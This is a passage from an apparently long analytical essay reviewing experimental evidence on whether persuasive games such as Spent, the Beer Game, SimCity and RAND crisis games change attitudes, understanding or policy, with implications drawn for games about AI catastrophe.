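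Changes in implicit attitudes were larger when people played for longer, when the game used stereotyping and when it gave players meaningful feedback. Since the analysis compares different studies, this doesn't show that making a particular game longer would make it more persuasive. Researchers who run long sessions may also choose better games or more willing players. With only 18 estimates, a few unusual studies could produce this pattern.

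Researchers sometimes leave disappointing results unpublished, which makes the published average too high. Kolek and colleagues looked for signs of this and judged the effect negligible. But they rated half of the studies at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in design or conduct could have distorted the results. If many studies let keen students choose the game, the average would be too high even if every study had been published.

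Some of the same researchers ran two experiments with *Czechoslovakia 38–89: Borderlands*, a game about the expulsion of the Sudeten Germans, a German-speaking minority, from Czechoslovakia after the Second World War. The first, *Can video games change attitudes towards history?* (Kolek, Šisler and colleagues, 2021), measured 148 young adults' attitudes to the expulsion as a whole and to specific aspects of it. Compared with a control group, players moved against the expulsion by 0.34 standard deviations on the general measure and 0.53 on the specific one. At a later follow-up, the specific effect was still 0.44, but the general effect had fallen to 0.16, which was not distinguishable from zero.

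The game mainly affected how fair players thought the expulsion was. They may have remembered particular injustices while their overall judgement moved back towards what it had been. Similarly, a player of an AI game might still believe that companies would hide an accident long after their estimate of the chance of catastrophe had returned to its old level. A follow-up survey that measured only that estimate would miss the lasting change.

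Kolek, Martinková and colleagues (*Is video games' effect on attitudes universal?*, 2024) again found changes in both general and specific attitudes in a second experiment, with 137 young adults from different backgrounds. They consider it particularly important that players take the perspective of people in the story. Neither experiment found a change in implicit attitudes, although the average effect in the meta-analysis was larger for implicit attitudes than for explicit ones.

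The climate story also asked players to take someone's perspective, and most did, so perspective-taking alone can't explain why one game changed attitudes and the other did not. Perhaps few of the young adults had a settled view of the expulsion, whereas most British and American adults have heard about climate change for decades. If so, AI catastrophe may be more like the expulsion, at least for people who are new to it. Kolek and colleagues' second experiment is slight evidence against this explanation, because they could not confirm that the importance players attached to their attitude affected how much it changed.

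### Six experiments with one poverty game

Researchers have tested Spent, a free online game about poverty, more thoroughly than almost any other game designed to persuade. An advertising agency made it in 2011 for a charity in Durham, North Carolina. The player is an unemployed single parent who has $1,000 and must get through 30 days. When the car breaks down, paying for repairs may leave too little for rent, but taking the bus may get the player fired for being late. People had played the game more than a million times by the end of its first year, and its creators petitioned members of Congress to try it.

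Roussos and Dovidio (2016), in *Playing below the poverty line*, feared that the poverty game Spent might backfire. Players decide what happens to their character, so they might conclude that poor people could escape poverty by making better decisions. They randomly assigned 227 online workers to play Spent, watch a recording of someone else playing it, or play a game about preparing for natural disasters.

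| Average after the session | Disaster game | Played Spent | Watched Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern (1–5) | 2.48 | 2.98 | 3.49 |
| Poverty is controllable (1–6) | 3.21 | 3.01 | 2.86 |
| Warmth towards the poor (1–50) | 32.4 | 34.3 | 36.4 |
| Support for anti-poverty policies (1–6) | 4.18 | 4.44 | 4.72 |

Those who watched differed significantly from the disaster-game players on all four measures, while those who played Spent differed significantly only on empathic concern. Roussos and Dovidio concluded that watching improved attitudes and playing had no effect. But the Spent players' averages were between those of the other two groups on every measure. Their support for policy averaged 0.26 points higher than the disaster-game players', and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.58, so playing may have had no effect or a fairly large one.

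The experiment also doesn't show that watching is better than playing. The researchers report a direct comparison on only one of these measures, empathic concern, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). The results didn't support the fear of a backfire either. Players felt more control over what happened in the game than watchers did, but they rated poverty as slightly less controllable than the disaster-game players did.

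The backfire appeared in a second experiment with 47 undergraduates at an Ivy League university, half of whom played Spent and half a game about recycling. Spent again had no overall effect on attitudes. The students had earlier answered questions about meritocracy, the belief that success reflects ability and effort. Among those who were sceptical of it, Spent players rated poverty as more controllable than recycling players did, by 0.62 points on a five-point scale, and felt less warmly towards the poor. Students who believed in meritocracy were unaffected.

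This danger is plausible, because someone who steers a president through an AI crisis could come to believe that one sensible leader would be enough to prevent it. But 47 students are very few for a result that depends on dividing them by both game and belief. Answers to the questions about meritocracy were also not very consistent with one another, so the questions may not have measured a single belief. The first experiment had nearly five times as many participants, and playing did not make poverty look more controllable to them overall.

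Piff and Wiwad (2020) report much more favourable results from students in western Canada. In an experiment with 164 students, those who played Spent attributed poverty more to people's circumstances than those who played Monopoly did, by 0.78 standard deviations, and were less tolerant of economic inequality, by 0.48. Monopoly was a questionable comparison, because a game about bankrupting one's opponents might make people more tolerant of inequality. The researchers recognised this, so they registered their predictions in advance and ran a larger experiment, with 611 students, in which the comparison group played nothing. The effects were smaller, at 0.50 standard deviations for circumstances and 0.20 for inequality.

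The day after the larger experiment, 91% of the students answered the questions again, and the effects were 0.31 and 0.22. About five months later the effects were 0.45 and 0.48, but only 18% replied. Ten minutes of play probably did not affect views of inequality more than twice as much after five months as on the day of play. The few who replied may have been unusual, and with about 50 people in each group, chance alone could change the estimate a lot.

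Comparing Spent players with people who played no game has its own weakness, because only the players had a strong hint of the answers the researchers hoped for. Piff and Wiwad acknowledge that this could have influenced the answers.

*Experiencing poverty in an online simulation* (Hernández-Ramos, Bachen and Raphael, 2019) describes a fifth experiment, which assigned 193 students at an American Catholic university to play either Spent or Free Rice for 15 minutes. Free Rice is a quiz in which every correct answer donates rice to the hungry. On a scale from 4 to 20, Spent players' tendency to blame poor people for their poverty fell from 10.39 to 9.76, a change that was only just statistically significant. Their tendency to blame society rose from 14.80 to 15.34, which narrowly missed significance. The quiz players' answers did not change significantly.

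Hernández-Ramos and colleagues found no significant difference on either scale when they compared the two groups directly. A change that just passes a statistical test in one group and fails it in the other may be nearly the same size in both. If they had surveyed only the Spent players, they would have had a modest success to report. They still describe Spent as having shifted players' beliefs, although their comparison group gives little support for this.

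### Where the Spent experiments agree

The experiments seem to contradict each other, but less so when we look at the size of the effects instead of which ones were statistically significant. Four of them asked about support for policies such as a higher minimum wage or more redistribution. Roussos and Dovidio's difference of 0.26 points can be put on the same footing as the others by dividing it by the spread of the answers:

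0.26 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 0.21.

| Experiment | Comparison group | People | Effect of playing on policy support | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roussos and Dovidio, first | Disaster game | 227, in three groups | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Hernández-Ramos and colleagues | Rice quiz | 193 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Piff and Wiwad, first | Monopoly | 164 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Piff and Wiwad, second | No game | 611 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

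The four effects range from 0.15 to 0.26 standard deviations, close to the meta-analysis average of 0.24, though only two have p-values below 0.05. The simplest reading is that Spent raises support for such policies by about a fifth of a standard deviation straight after play, and that the smaller experiments could not reliably detect this. The results vary more on whether players change their minds about the causes of poverty, perhaps partly because each team used different questions.

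Ruggiero ran the largest Spent experiment, with 5,139 pupils in 200 American school classes, and reported it in *The effect of playing a persuasive game on attitude and affective learning*. According to Hernández-Ramos and colleagues, Ruggiero found that playing Spent improved affective learning about homelessness, which includes feelings, motivation and values, more than reading did. According to the trade publication Game Developer, an earlier favourable study of Spent in students measured active engagement, not whether attitudes became more positive or negative. Students can become very interested in homelessness without their opinion of homeless people improving.

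Ruggiero assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, apparently after matching similar classes. Pupils in the same class share a teacher and talk to each other. If one teacher introduces the game enthusiastically, 25 pupils may all give warmer answers. The experiment therefore provides less information than 5,139 separate people would, although 200 classes is still a large number.

Hernández-Ramos and colleagues invited their students to sign a real petition for a higher federal minimum wage. Only 23% of the Spent players said they had signed, compared with 41% of the quiz players, even though Spent players expressed more support for anti-poverty policies, including a higher minimum wage. The researchers also gave each student ten one-dollar bills and let them donate some to a local charity from behind a privacy screen. Spent players gave slightly more, but the difference was of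 borderline statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Spent players may have been upset or tired, and their questionnaire was a little longer. Or the game may have taught them that political action is useless. Their only chance to act collectively in the game is to speak up for a union, and players who do so get fired. When the researchers asked 55 of the Spent players how people can get out of poverty, only two mentioned government aid or higher wages. When asked how to change the game so that people would not stay poor, 60% of those who had not signed the petition couldn't suggest anything, compared with 23% of those who had. These answers are consistent with the game having taught players that political action is useless, but they don't test that explanation, because only 13 of the 55 had signed, and people who believe in political action may both sign petitions and think of more remedies,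 whatever game they play.

### Games compared with texts

An organiser who wants to inform people about a danger could give them something to read instead of a game. In *Gamification and Climate Change Engagement* (2024), Daniel Fernández Galeote reviewed 64 studies and 80 existing games, then used the lessons to design a story game, *Climate Connected: Outbreak*. *Text- and game-based communication for climate change attitude, self-efficacy, and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment with 105 people that compared the game on an ordinary computer, the game in virtual reality, and a text.

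Attitudes to climate change and people's sense of their own efficacy improved in all three groups, with no significant differences between them. The groups also made similar commitments to act, and ten days later reported carrying them out to a similar extent. People enjoyed virtual reality most, but those who enjoyed their experience more, or felt more immersed, did not change their attitudes more. This is some evidence against the idea that games persuade by absorbing people, although Green and Brock's study of stories found that more absorbed readers agreed more with the story.

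With about 35 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed an advantage of 0.24 standard deviations, the average effect in the meta-analysis. Its result makes a very large advantage for the game unlikely, but doesn't show that games and texts are equally good. *Climate Change at Your Doorstep* also compared a game with a text, each set either near the 126 participants' homes or far away. All four versions had similar effects on how distant climate change felt.

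In the experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, by contrast, people who co-wrote a story about their own lives felt closer to the problem than people who read an expert's story. Co-writing lets participants include their own jobs, streets and families, which a game with a fixed script does not. No experiment described here has directly compared co-writing with such a game, but this difference would be a good first thing to test.

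Fernández Galeote concludes that a game can engage people as effectively as traditional media and be more enjoyable. These experiments don't measure whether enjoyment makes people more willing to take part, because everyone in them had agreed to do so before receiving either a game or a text. Outside a laboratory, an official who would never finish a 40-page report on AI risk might accept an invitation to a game. To measure that advantage, researchers would have to offer a game to some officials and a report to others, then survey everyone they invited, including those who declined.

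### Why the surveys look better

Several differences between the studies could explain why World Climate's surveys show more favourable results than these experiments. Only one, the presence of a comparison group, has been tested directly.

Comparison groups often change too. The placebo players in the UK became more willing to discuss climate change, and people who read a text improved as much as those who played *Climate Connected: Outbreak*. In each case, a survey of the players alone would have found a real change, but it would have been wrong to conclude that people needed a game. A comparison group can also increase the estimated effect. In Piff and Wiwad's experiments, the effect on views of inequality was larger when the comparison group played Monopoly than when it played no game, possibly because playing Monopoly shifted views in the opposite direction.

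The studies also measure different things. The World Climate surveys cover the whole session, while Muradova and Beauvais measured only what playing added to the information provided. A session can be worth attending even if playing adds little to that information.

Playing with other people may also matter. All the players in these computer experiments made their decisions alone, whereas World Climate's players argue face to face and then have a debrief. Hernández-Ramos and colleagues suggest that 15 minutes of Spent without a debrief may be too little for players to grasp the social causes of poverty. They reviewed earlier research on poverty simulations that people play together in a room, and found that most strengthened belief in social causes in the short term. In one study that followed participants for longer, the change did not last. None of the experiments randomly assigned people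 to play the same game alone or in a group, or with or without a debrief, so this explanation remains untested.

Players of World Climate can also revise pledges that fall short, whereas players of the climate story cannot prevent the bad ending. Players' choices affect what happens in Spent, but none of Roussos and Dovidio's players saved enough for the next month's rent. Hopeless endings may or may not make people resigned, but they give players no practice at finding something that works. *Gameful interventions for pro-environmental attitude change* (2025) reports that persuasive design and message framing can be effective in climate games, and discusses how to balance fear with empowerment. An experiment comparing scripted and model-driven versions of the same game would still be needed to show how much the model contributes.

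Spent's results suggest another explanation, which is also untested. Players of Spent lose a job because they have no sick pay, or run out of money because wages are low, so they have seen how sick pay and higher wages would have helped when the researchers ask about them. Players of the climate story see their home flood, and the researchers then ask about fossil-fuel taxes, which the player's future self is a century too late to use. The story makes the harm vivid but does little to connect it to the taxes.

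An AI game that ends with machines in control may have the same gap. Its players might leave shaken but with no clearer idea of whether licensing laboratories or inspecting data centres would have changed the outcome. To test this, researchers could randomly assign players to two versions with the same catastrophe. One version would also show a rule that could have stopped it, and why that rule had failed or never been passed. If only the players who saw the rule changed their views of it, then learning how it could have stopped the catastrophe would matter more than the fear.

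## Whether players learn how the system works or only how the game works

A game that shows players how a rule could have prevented a catastrophe will mislead them if its designer was wrong about the rule. Even if the designer was right, players may learn which moves win without learning why. People who teach with games about beer distribution, cities and the economy have worried about this for decades, and some have tested players on questions with known answers.

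### Stocks, flows and delays

Many of those questions concern stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that builds up or runs down, such as the water in a bathtub. Flows are the rates at which it fills and drains, so that

water at the end = water at the start + water that ran in − water that ran out.

World Climate's players discover that the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere can keep rising even while emissions fall. Delays make a stock like this harder to control. For example, someone who turns up the heat in a shower and feels no change may turn it up again, then get scalded when the hot water arrives.

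A country's supply of AI chips works the same way. If a country buys 100,000 advanced chips a year and retires 20,000, a treaty that halves its purchases still leaves it gaining 30,000 chips a year. A player who expects the treaty to shrink the country's computing power has confused the number of chips it buys each year with the number it has.

Educated adults often make this mistake. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students, mostly from MIT, a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. Almost all could say when the most people entered (96%) and left (95%). Only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest.

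No arithmetic is needed to see that the store was fullest at minute 13, because more people entered than left until then and more left than entered afterwards. But 29% of the students chose minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock rises and falls in step with its flow. In another experiment, they asked 282 students to draw the number of people in the store over time. Of the 46% who drew it wrongly, 71% copied the shape of the arrivals or of the gap between arrivals and departures.

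The researchers then tried to make the problem easier. They cut the data from 30 minutes to 12, replaced the graph with a table or plain text, and changed the setting from a store to a bathtub or a pair of cars. None of this reliably improved the answers, although only 13 people got the bathtub version. The researchers also let 32 undergraduates leave as soon as they had answered everything correctly, to give them a reason to concentrate. Only five worked out on their first try when the store was fullest. An experimenter told the others which answers were wrong, and they tried again. Six still hadn't found the fullest minute after an hour.

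In many games, a failed plan likewise shows players that something was wrong but not what. A student could reach the right answer by guessing one minute after another and still not understand accumulation. Explanations help, but half of World Climate's players still got a similar question wrong after hearing one.

Some people seem to lack even the basic idea of accumulation. Cronin and colleagues told 37 undergraduates that ten people enter an empty store each minute and five leave, and asked how many were inside after each of the first five minutes. Nearly half got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25.

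### The Beer Game

In the Beer Game, which MIT developed for management students, four people run the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory that supply a brand of beer. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place their own with the next firm up the chain. Beer takes three or four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Storing a case costs 50 cents a week and an unfilled order costs a dollar a week, so players want small stocks that never run out. Players aren't allowed to talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

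Customer demand changes only once, rising from four cases of beer a week to eight in week 5. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed 11 games with 44 players, including students and senior executives. Their costs averaged ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. As stocks ran out, first at the retailer and then up the chain, each player ordered more. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, a rise of 28 after customers had increased their purchases by only four. When the beer arrived, players who had run short had far too much.

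Sterman found that players' orders mostly followed a simple pattern. They replaced what they expected to sell and then tried to make up part of any shortfall. In simplified form, the second part is

extra order = a × (shortfall − b × extra beer already on its way).

Here, a is the share of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and b is how much they account for beer they have ordered but not received. Suppose a player is 20 cases short, a is 0.65, and nothing arrives for three weeks. If b is 1, the player orders 13, 4.6 and 1.6 extra cases, or about 19 in total. If b is 0, the player orders 13 extra cases three times, or 39 in total, which is nearly twice what they needed. Sterman compares ignoring undelivered orders to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because you are still hungry. The average player's b was 0.34.

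Afterwards, the facilitator asks players to sketch what they think customers bought. Most draw a rise to between 12 and 40 cases a week, then a steep fall. They blame the customers for their losses, and many say they could have done better with better forecasts. When the facilitator reveals the actual orders, many are shocked and some refuse to believe them.

The players' guess was understandable, because someone running the factory had seen the distributor's orders rise and then collapse but could not see what customers were buying. But even a perfect forecast would not have helped a player who forgot about the beer already on its way. One factory player who fully accounted for that beer made the swings in orders smaller instead of larger, so the game's rules did not force anyone to create them.

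People found the game vivid but came away with a false explanation of what had happened. They learned the true cause only because the facilitator could turn over the cards. Something similar could happen in an AI game if one team starts a secret project, a rival discovers it and speeds up, and the first team concludes that the rival was always reckless. The facilitator could correct that mistake by revealing every team's secret moves in the debrief, which would show who started the race in that session but not how real laboratories would behave.

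The Beer Game leaves out almost everything about a real company, so Sterman compared its results with American production data from 1947 to 1987. Real production also swung up and down, and the swings were larger and came later the further production was from the consumer. This supports the game's main lesson, but doesn't show that real managers make the players' mistake of forgetting their own orders. Sterman doubts that they do, and suggests instead that each firm can't see what its competitors have ordered.

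### Measuring players' causal models

The Beer Game's designers know the right answer, so they can tell from one sketch whether a player has misunderstood. It takes more effort to find out how a player thinks a whole economy or climate works. In *Measuring the Effect of Systems Thinking Interventions on Mental Models*, Doyle, Radzicki and Trees criticise the usual method, in which a facilitator draws out people's ideas in a group discussion. The facilitator may hint at which ideas are better, and a group can agree on a diagram that some of its members don't believe.

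Doyle and colleagues showed students a graph of the American economy's ups and downs since 1800 and asked each student individually to explain the pattern. The students then played a game about the "long wave", a proposed decades-long cycle of expansion and depression. After a debrief, they answered the question again. The researchers turned each student's explanation into a diagram of causes and effects, without knowing which group the student belonged to.

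Before the game, the students mostly attributed booms and depressions to isolated events such as wars and inventions, and hardly mentioned managers' decisions. Afterwards, 52% of the 25 students named those decisions, and 36% named excess capital, meaning more factories and machines than firms need. But 68% still named war, down from 80%, and 60% named technological advance, up from 56%. Most had added the game's main points to their old explanations, and very few understood its model in detail.

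Doyle and colleagues note that an old causal model usually stays in memory, and that people may rely on it when they make decisions because they have used it more often than the new one. An official might be able to explain after an AI game how competition leads companies to skip safety tests, then return to work and write a policy aimed only at hackers. A survey on the day of the game would not detect this.

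Another problem with this study's measure of success is that many economists doubt that the long wave exists. A student who learned the expert explanation perfectly would have understood a model but might have learned nothing about the economy.

In *Impact of gameplay vs. reading on mental models of social-ecological systems* (2021), O'Garra, Reckien and colleagues randomly assigned 41 adults in Boston to play a card game about the Arctic or read an illustrated article with similar content. Players build food webs from species cards and lose animals that depend on sea ice when carbon pollution melts it. Before and after playing or reading, each person drew a map of the Arctic system, with arrows showing what affects what and how strongly.

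Readers' overall gains were about twice as large as players', although the researchers had expected the game to teach people more. Players did about as well as readers on some parts of the system, including the climate, the lower levels of the food chain, and the human actions that harm or protect the Arctic. Players were at a disadvantage because they had to learn the rules, they played only one round of about 40 minutes, and most saw a less complete food web than the one in the article. The researchers also left out a debrief about the content because they wanted to imitate playing at home.

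Many of the scores measured how complex a map was, not how accurate it was. Adding five false arrows between concepts raises the score for number of connections as much as adding five true ones. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each arrow with an expert's map, but experts on AI takeover would draw very different maps.

### Better decisions without better understanding

Some researchers measure players' decisions instead of their explanations. For *Experience in a Climate Simulator*, Choudhary and Dutt (2021) recruited 160 people in India to manage an imaginary income over 36 simulated years. Each year, players could spend money to reduce the chance of climate disasters, buy insurance against the losses, or keep the money. Half saw graphs of the risk, pictures of floods and droughts, and the money they had lost. The rest read a description of how the risk worked and got no feedback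 on their choices.

Players randomly assigned to receive feedback invested an average of 54% of their available money, compared with 33% for those without it. The feedback group also spent more on prevention (34% against 20%) but bought life insurance less often. Choudhary and Dutt conclude that such simulators could increase people's understanding of climate change.

The experiment doesn't test that conclusion, because the researchers didn't ask players how the system worked or give them a new problem to solve. A player could learn that spending more leads to fewer floods on the screen without knowing why. The researchers also point out that players who had lost money might no longer have been able to afford insurance, while they could still spend any amount on prevention, so part of the change in their choices may have come from the game's prices.

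The design does contain a partial test of understanding. The risk of disaster followed one of two formulas, depending on the group. Under the first, spending half of all income on prevention reduced the yearly risk to

1 − 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.575, or about 58%.

Under the second, the same spending reduced it only to

1 − 0.85 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

Moderate spending bought far less safety under the second formula, so players who had worked out how spending affected safety might have chosen different strategies under the two formulas. Players who got feedback invested similar amounts under both. This gives no sign that they had learned which formula they faced, though the evidence is weak because two different strategies could have the same average cost.

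O'Neill, Keith and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?*, reviewed 32 studies of people who built or used such models. Only eight measured how well people made decisions, and all eight took place in laboratories. The researchers warn against inferring understanding from performance or the reverse. A player may do well because they know the controls, or may understand the system and still manage it badly. One of the reviewed studies suggests that people can make good decisions if they understand a few key relationships, which is encouraging for games that can't cover everything.

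A stronger test would measure transfer, which is whether people can apply what they learned to a new problem with the same structure. Researchers could ask players of a game about carbon dioxide a question about national debt, which also keeps rising when the yearly deficit shrinks. O'Neill and colleagues found that researchers had largely neglected both transfer and whether learning lasts. Choudhary and Dutt, however, cite an earlier experiment in which people who had used a different climate simulator held fewer misconceptions about the climate system than people who had not.

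The party game in *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* avoids part of the problem because its players interact with real AI. They try to reproduce a picture by giving an image generator as short a description as possible, so they have to guess what it will fill in by default, such as a middle-aged white man, whom it tends to draw when asked for a "CEO". Before the game, 38% of players' answers about these defaults were accurate, compared with 73% after it, and only 1% of answers went from accurate to flawed.

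The questions covered the same habits as the game, so they didn't test transfer. But what the generator drew could not depend on the designers' beliefs, so players who guessed wrong could find out. Designers of an AI catastrophe game can't do this for systems that don't exist yet, but they could do something similar for current ones, perhaps by letting players test whether a real model follows an instruction to stop.

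### SimCity and its tax rate

SimCity, released in 1989, put millions of people in charge of an imaginary city. Players zone land, build roads and power stations, set taxes and watch the inhabitants arrive or leave. The game's designer, Will Wright, said, "Playing the game is the process of discovering how the model works." Critics worried that players would think they had discovered how real cities work.

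In The American Prospect (1994), Paul Starr, a sociologist who had worked on President Clinton's health plan, recalled complaining that the game was biased against mixing homes and shops. His eleven-year-old daughter replied that this was "just the way the game works". A White House colleague had given him nearly the same answer when he objected to an assumption in the model that the Congressional Budget Office was likely to use to assess health reforms. The colleague told him that objecting was pointless and that the policy would have to fit the model.

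Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with computers, told a similar story in *Seeing Through Computers* (1997). A teenager called Marcia recited her ten most useful rules for SimCity, one of which was that raising taxes always leads to riots. Turkle thought Marcia had no language for distinguishing this rule of the game from the rules of a real city. *Seeing Like a Simulation* (RealClearBooks, 2024) describes how its writer, at 20, believed "dogmatically" in mass transit, dense cities and a nine per cent tax rate, all learned from SimCity and its strategy guides.

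These stories show that such confusion is possible, but not that it is common. Marcia was giving advice on how to win, and might have answered differently if someone had asked about her own town. The writer in RealClearBooks now describes those convictions as gameplay beliefs. A researcher could settle this by asking players what a tax rise does in SimCity and then what it does in a real city, and comparing their answers about the real city with those of people who had played a different game.

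Defenders of simulation games can reply that every argument simplifies. A columnist who argues against higher taxes also assumes something about how residents respond, but seldom gives a figure, whereas a game designer has to choose one. In SimCity, for example, a city exports 70% of its industrial output and consumes 70% of its commercial output. An economist can compare those percentages with a real city's and say that they are wrong. Starr accepts that all simulations simplify, and thinks SimCity is fairly harmless because its numbers are obviously fictional. He would worry more about a similar game that used real maps and data.

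The reply works only if people can see the rules and have a reason to look at them. Most SimCity players never saw the 70% figures. People also tend to notice only the assumptions they dislike. Starr objected to the treatment of mixed development, while FEE, an American free-market organisation, published a commentary objecting that players have to zone land, although Houston has developed well without zoning. If a group of officials all believe that AI companies respond mainly to competition, they may never notice that an AI game is built on the same assumption. And Starr's experience at the White House shows that finding a questionable assumption is not enough if nobody is willing to change it.

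### When a simplification does harm

Wright told Starr that SimCity exaggerates the effects of players' decisions because many real effects would be too small to notice. An AI game might exaggerate risk for the same reason. Whether this misleads players depends on what they use the game to decide.

In an invented world, an AI catastrophe can happen in two ways. There is a 12% chance that a company's own AI system causes one, and an 8% chance that thieves steal a system and cause one. For simplicity, the two cannot both happen, so the total risk is 20%. A government can monitor companies' systems, which removes three-quarters of the first risk, or improve security, which removes three-quarters of the second. Monitoring leaves a risk of 3 + 8 = 11%, and security leaves 12 + 2 = 14%, so monitoring is the better choice if the two policies cost the same. The table compares this world with three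 games that simplify it.

| Version | Risk with no policy | With monitoring | With better security |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented world | 20% | 11% | 14% |
| Game that doubles both risks | 40% | 22% | 28% |
| Game that leaves out theft | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| Game that leaves out companies' own systems | 8% | 8% | 2% |

Players of the game that doubles both risks will worry too much but still choose monitoring. Players of the game about theft alone will choose security and think monitoring useless. The theft game's designer may have left out companies' own systems only because a robbery makes a better story. Its players will worry less than they should, so a critic who looked only for exaggerated alarm would miss the error.

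A simplification that keeps the ranking of policies can still mislead players about a different decision. Suppose monitoring is worth its cost only if it reduces the risk by at least 15 percentage points. In the invented world it reduces the risk by 9 points, so the government should not pay for it, but in the game with doubled risks it reduces the risk by 18, so players will want to. The game that leaves out theft leads players to the better policy if they can afford only one, but a government that relied on it and could afford both would wrongly decide that security was a waste of money.

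Nobody knows the true figures for AI, so designers can't check their games against the first row. But they can change one assumption at a time and see whether the ranking of policies changes. Players can take a win for monitoring fairly seriously if it holds under every assumption that informed people find plausible. If monitoring wins only when theft is rare, they have learned that the choice depends on how common theft is. The two AI Futures exercises, in which different governments were worried, suggested this kind of dependence.

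### Accuracy or suspicion

Players can also become more alarmed without getting better at telling real dangers from false ones. Psychologists who study games that teach people to spot false news have argued about this problem. In *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, the player spreads misinformation to learn the tricks its producers use. Afterwards, people rate false headlines as less reliable than they did before, but they would also do this if the game had only made them distrust all headlines.

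Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five earlier studies of these games in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (2023). They found that, when the true and false headlines were comparable, players had become more willing to call any headline false but no better at telling the two apart.

A hypothetical example shows how to separate the two effects. A researcher gives players 20 reports of dangerous behaviour by AI systems, ten real and ten false. One player flags 6 of the real reports and 3 of the false ones as dangers before the game, and 8 and 5 afterwards. If the survey had included only real reports, the player's score would have risen from 60% to 80%. But across all 20 reports, the player classified 13 correctly both times (6 flagged and 7 dismissed before the game, 8 flagged and 5 dismissed after it).

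Researchers often measure the ability to tell the two apart with a number called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of real dangers flagged) − z(share of false dangers flagged).

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, larger shares become positive and smaller ones negative. Someone who guesses at random flags both kinds equally often and scores 0. For this player,

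before: d′ = 0.253 − (−0.524) ≈ 0.78

after: d′ = 0.842 − 0 ≈ 0.84

The player flags many more reports after the game, but is hardly any better at telling which are real.

Greater suspicion can still be worthwhile if missing a real danger is much worse than raising a false alarm. How much worse it must be depends on how common real dangers are. If 10 of every 100 reports are real, the player catches two more real dangers after the game but raises 18 more false alarms, so the added suspicion is worthwhile only if a miss does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Someone might well accept that tradeoff when the possible danger is extinction, but they should defend it as a choice about which mistakes to risk, because the game has not made the player better at telling real dangers from false ones.

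Researchers who favour the false-news games have replied with new evidence. Leder and colleagues reported in 2024 that players got better at telling true from false when the game ended with exercises that included feedback on whether their answers were right. Simchon and colleagues later combined experiments on several ways of warning people about misinformation, including games, and found that people got better at telling true from false without becoming more suspicious in general. This supports the method as a whole, but it doesn't show that the original games worked without the exercises. Organisers of AI games could add similar exercises using documented and invented incidents.

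## Whether government war games and crisis exercises changed policy

The organisers of AI exercises most want to reach officials, but most of the people who have answered questionnaires about games were students, online volunteers or members of the public. American officials have played war games about nuclear war, Vietnam and Taiwan, and have run exercises about pandemics. Historians can see what the government did after each one but seldom what the players believed beforehand, so it is hard to tell whether the game made any difference.

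### The argument inside RAND

In a crisis game, teams play governments in an imagined international crisis. RAND did much of the early work on such games, and in 1964 Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued about their value in drafts sent through RAND's internal mail, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (A Horse of Peas, 2007). Levine thought the argument still mattered 27 years later, and *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) published the whole exchange.

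Another post on A Horse of Peas (2007) summarises Levine's main worries. Players who live through one scenario may come to think it probable when they have learned only that it is plausible, because it feels more real than the scenarios they didn't play. Carroll's election experiment supported this worry fourteen years after Levine raised it. Levine also worried that the game rests on "ersatz history", which departs from present events, and "ersatz people", who don't resemble the leaders they portray. If a report words a game's result like a policy conclusion, some readers will take it for one, even if the game was no evidence for it.

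Schelling replied that a true game has at least two teams that don't know each other's plans. Bluffs, dares and misunderstandings arise only between separate teams, since one team working together can't misread itself. He compared the problem to that of an artist who hides a face in a picture and so can't judge how hard it is to spot. In a 1987 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020), he added what he called an impossibility theorem, which holds that no one, however rigorous or imaginative, can draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him".

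The theorem is true, but it shows only that a planner needs other people, and a sceptical colleague might supply the ideas the planner missed with less effort than a game. A better argument for games is that a team has trouble seeing how its own actions look to the other side. Suppose the American team in an AI game offers to open its data centres to Chinese inspectors. Its members know the offer is sincere, so they may not realise that it looks like a trick until the Chinese team turns it down.

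Levine and Schelling can both be right about that session. The American players discovered that a sincere offer can fail because it looks suspicious, and Schelling defends the value of that discovery. The players may also overestimate how often this would happen, which is Levine's objection.

Jones answered the charge of ersatz history by suggesting that designers start from current news and add only future equipment. He wrote that the quarrels between Israel and the Arab states, and between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, would probably still exist in 1970, and they did. This is a fair defence of games about old quarrels, which tend to last, but it helps much less with AI games because they are about the future equipment itself.

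### What 82 players said afterwards

The nearest thing to a test of Levine's first worry is a survey of players from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield and colleagues had run nine crisis games since 1958. Barringer and Whaley (1965) questioned 82 of the 148 players for *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*. A third did policy or staff work, and the rest were in research or teaching. The group included diplomats, military officers and people from the CIA.

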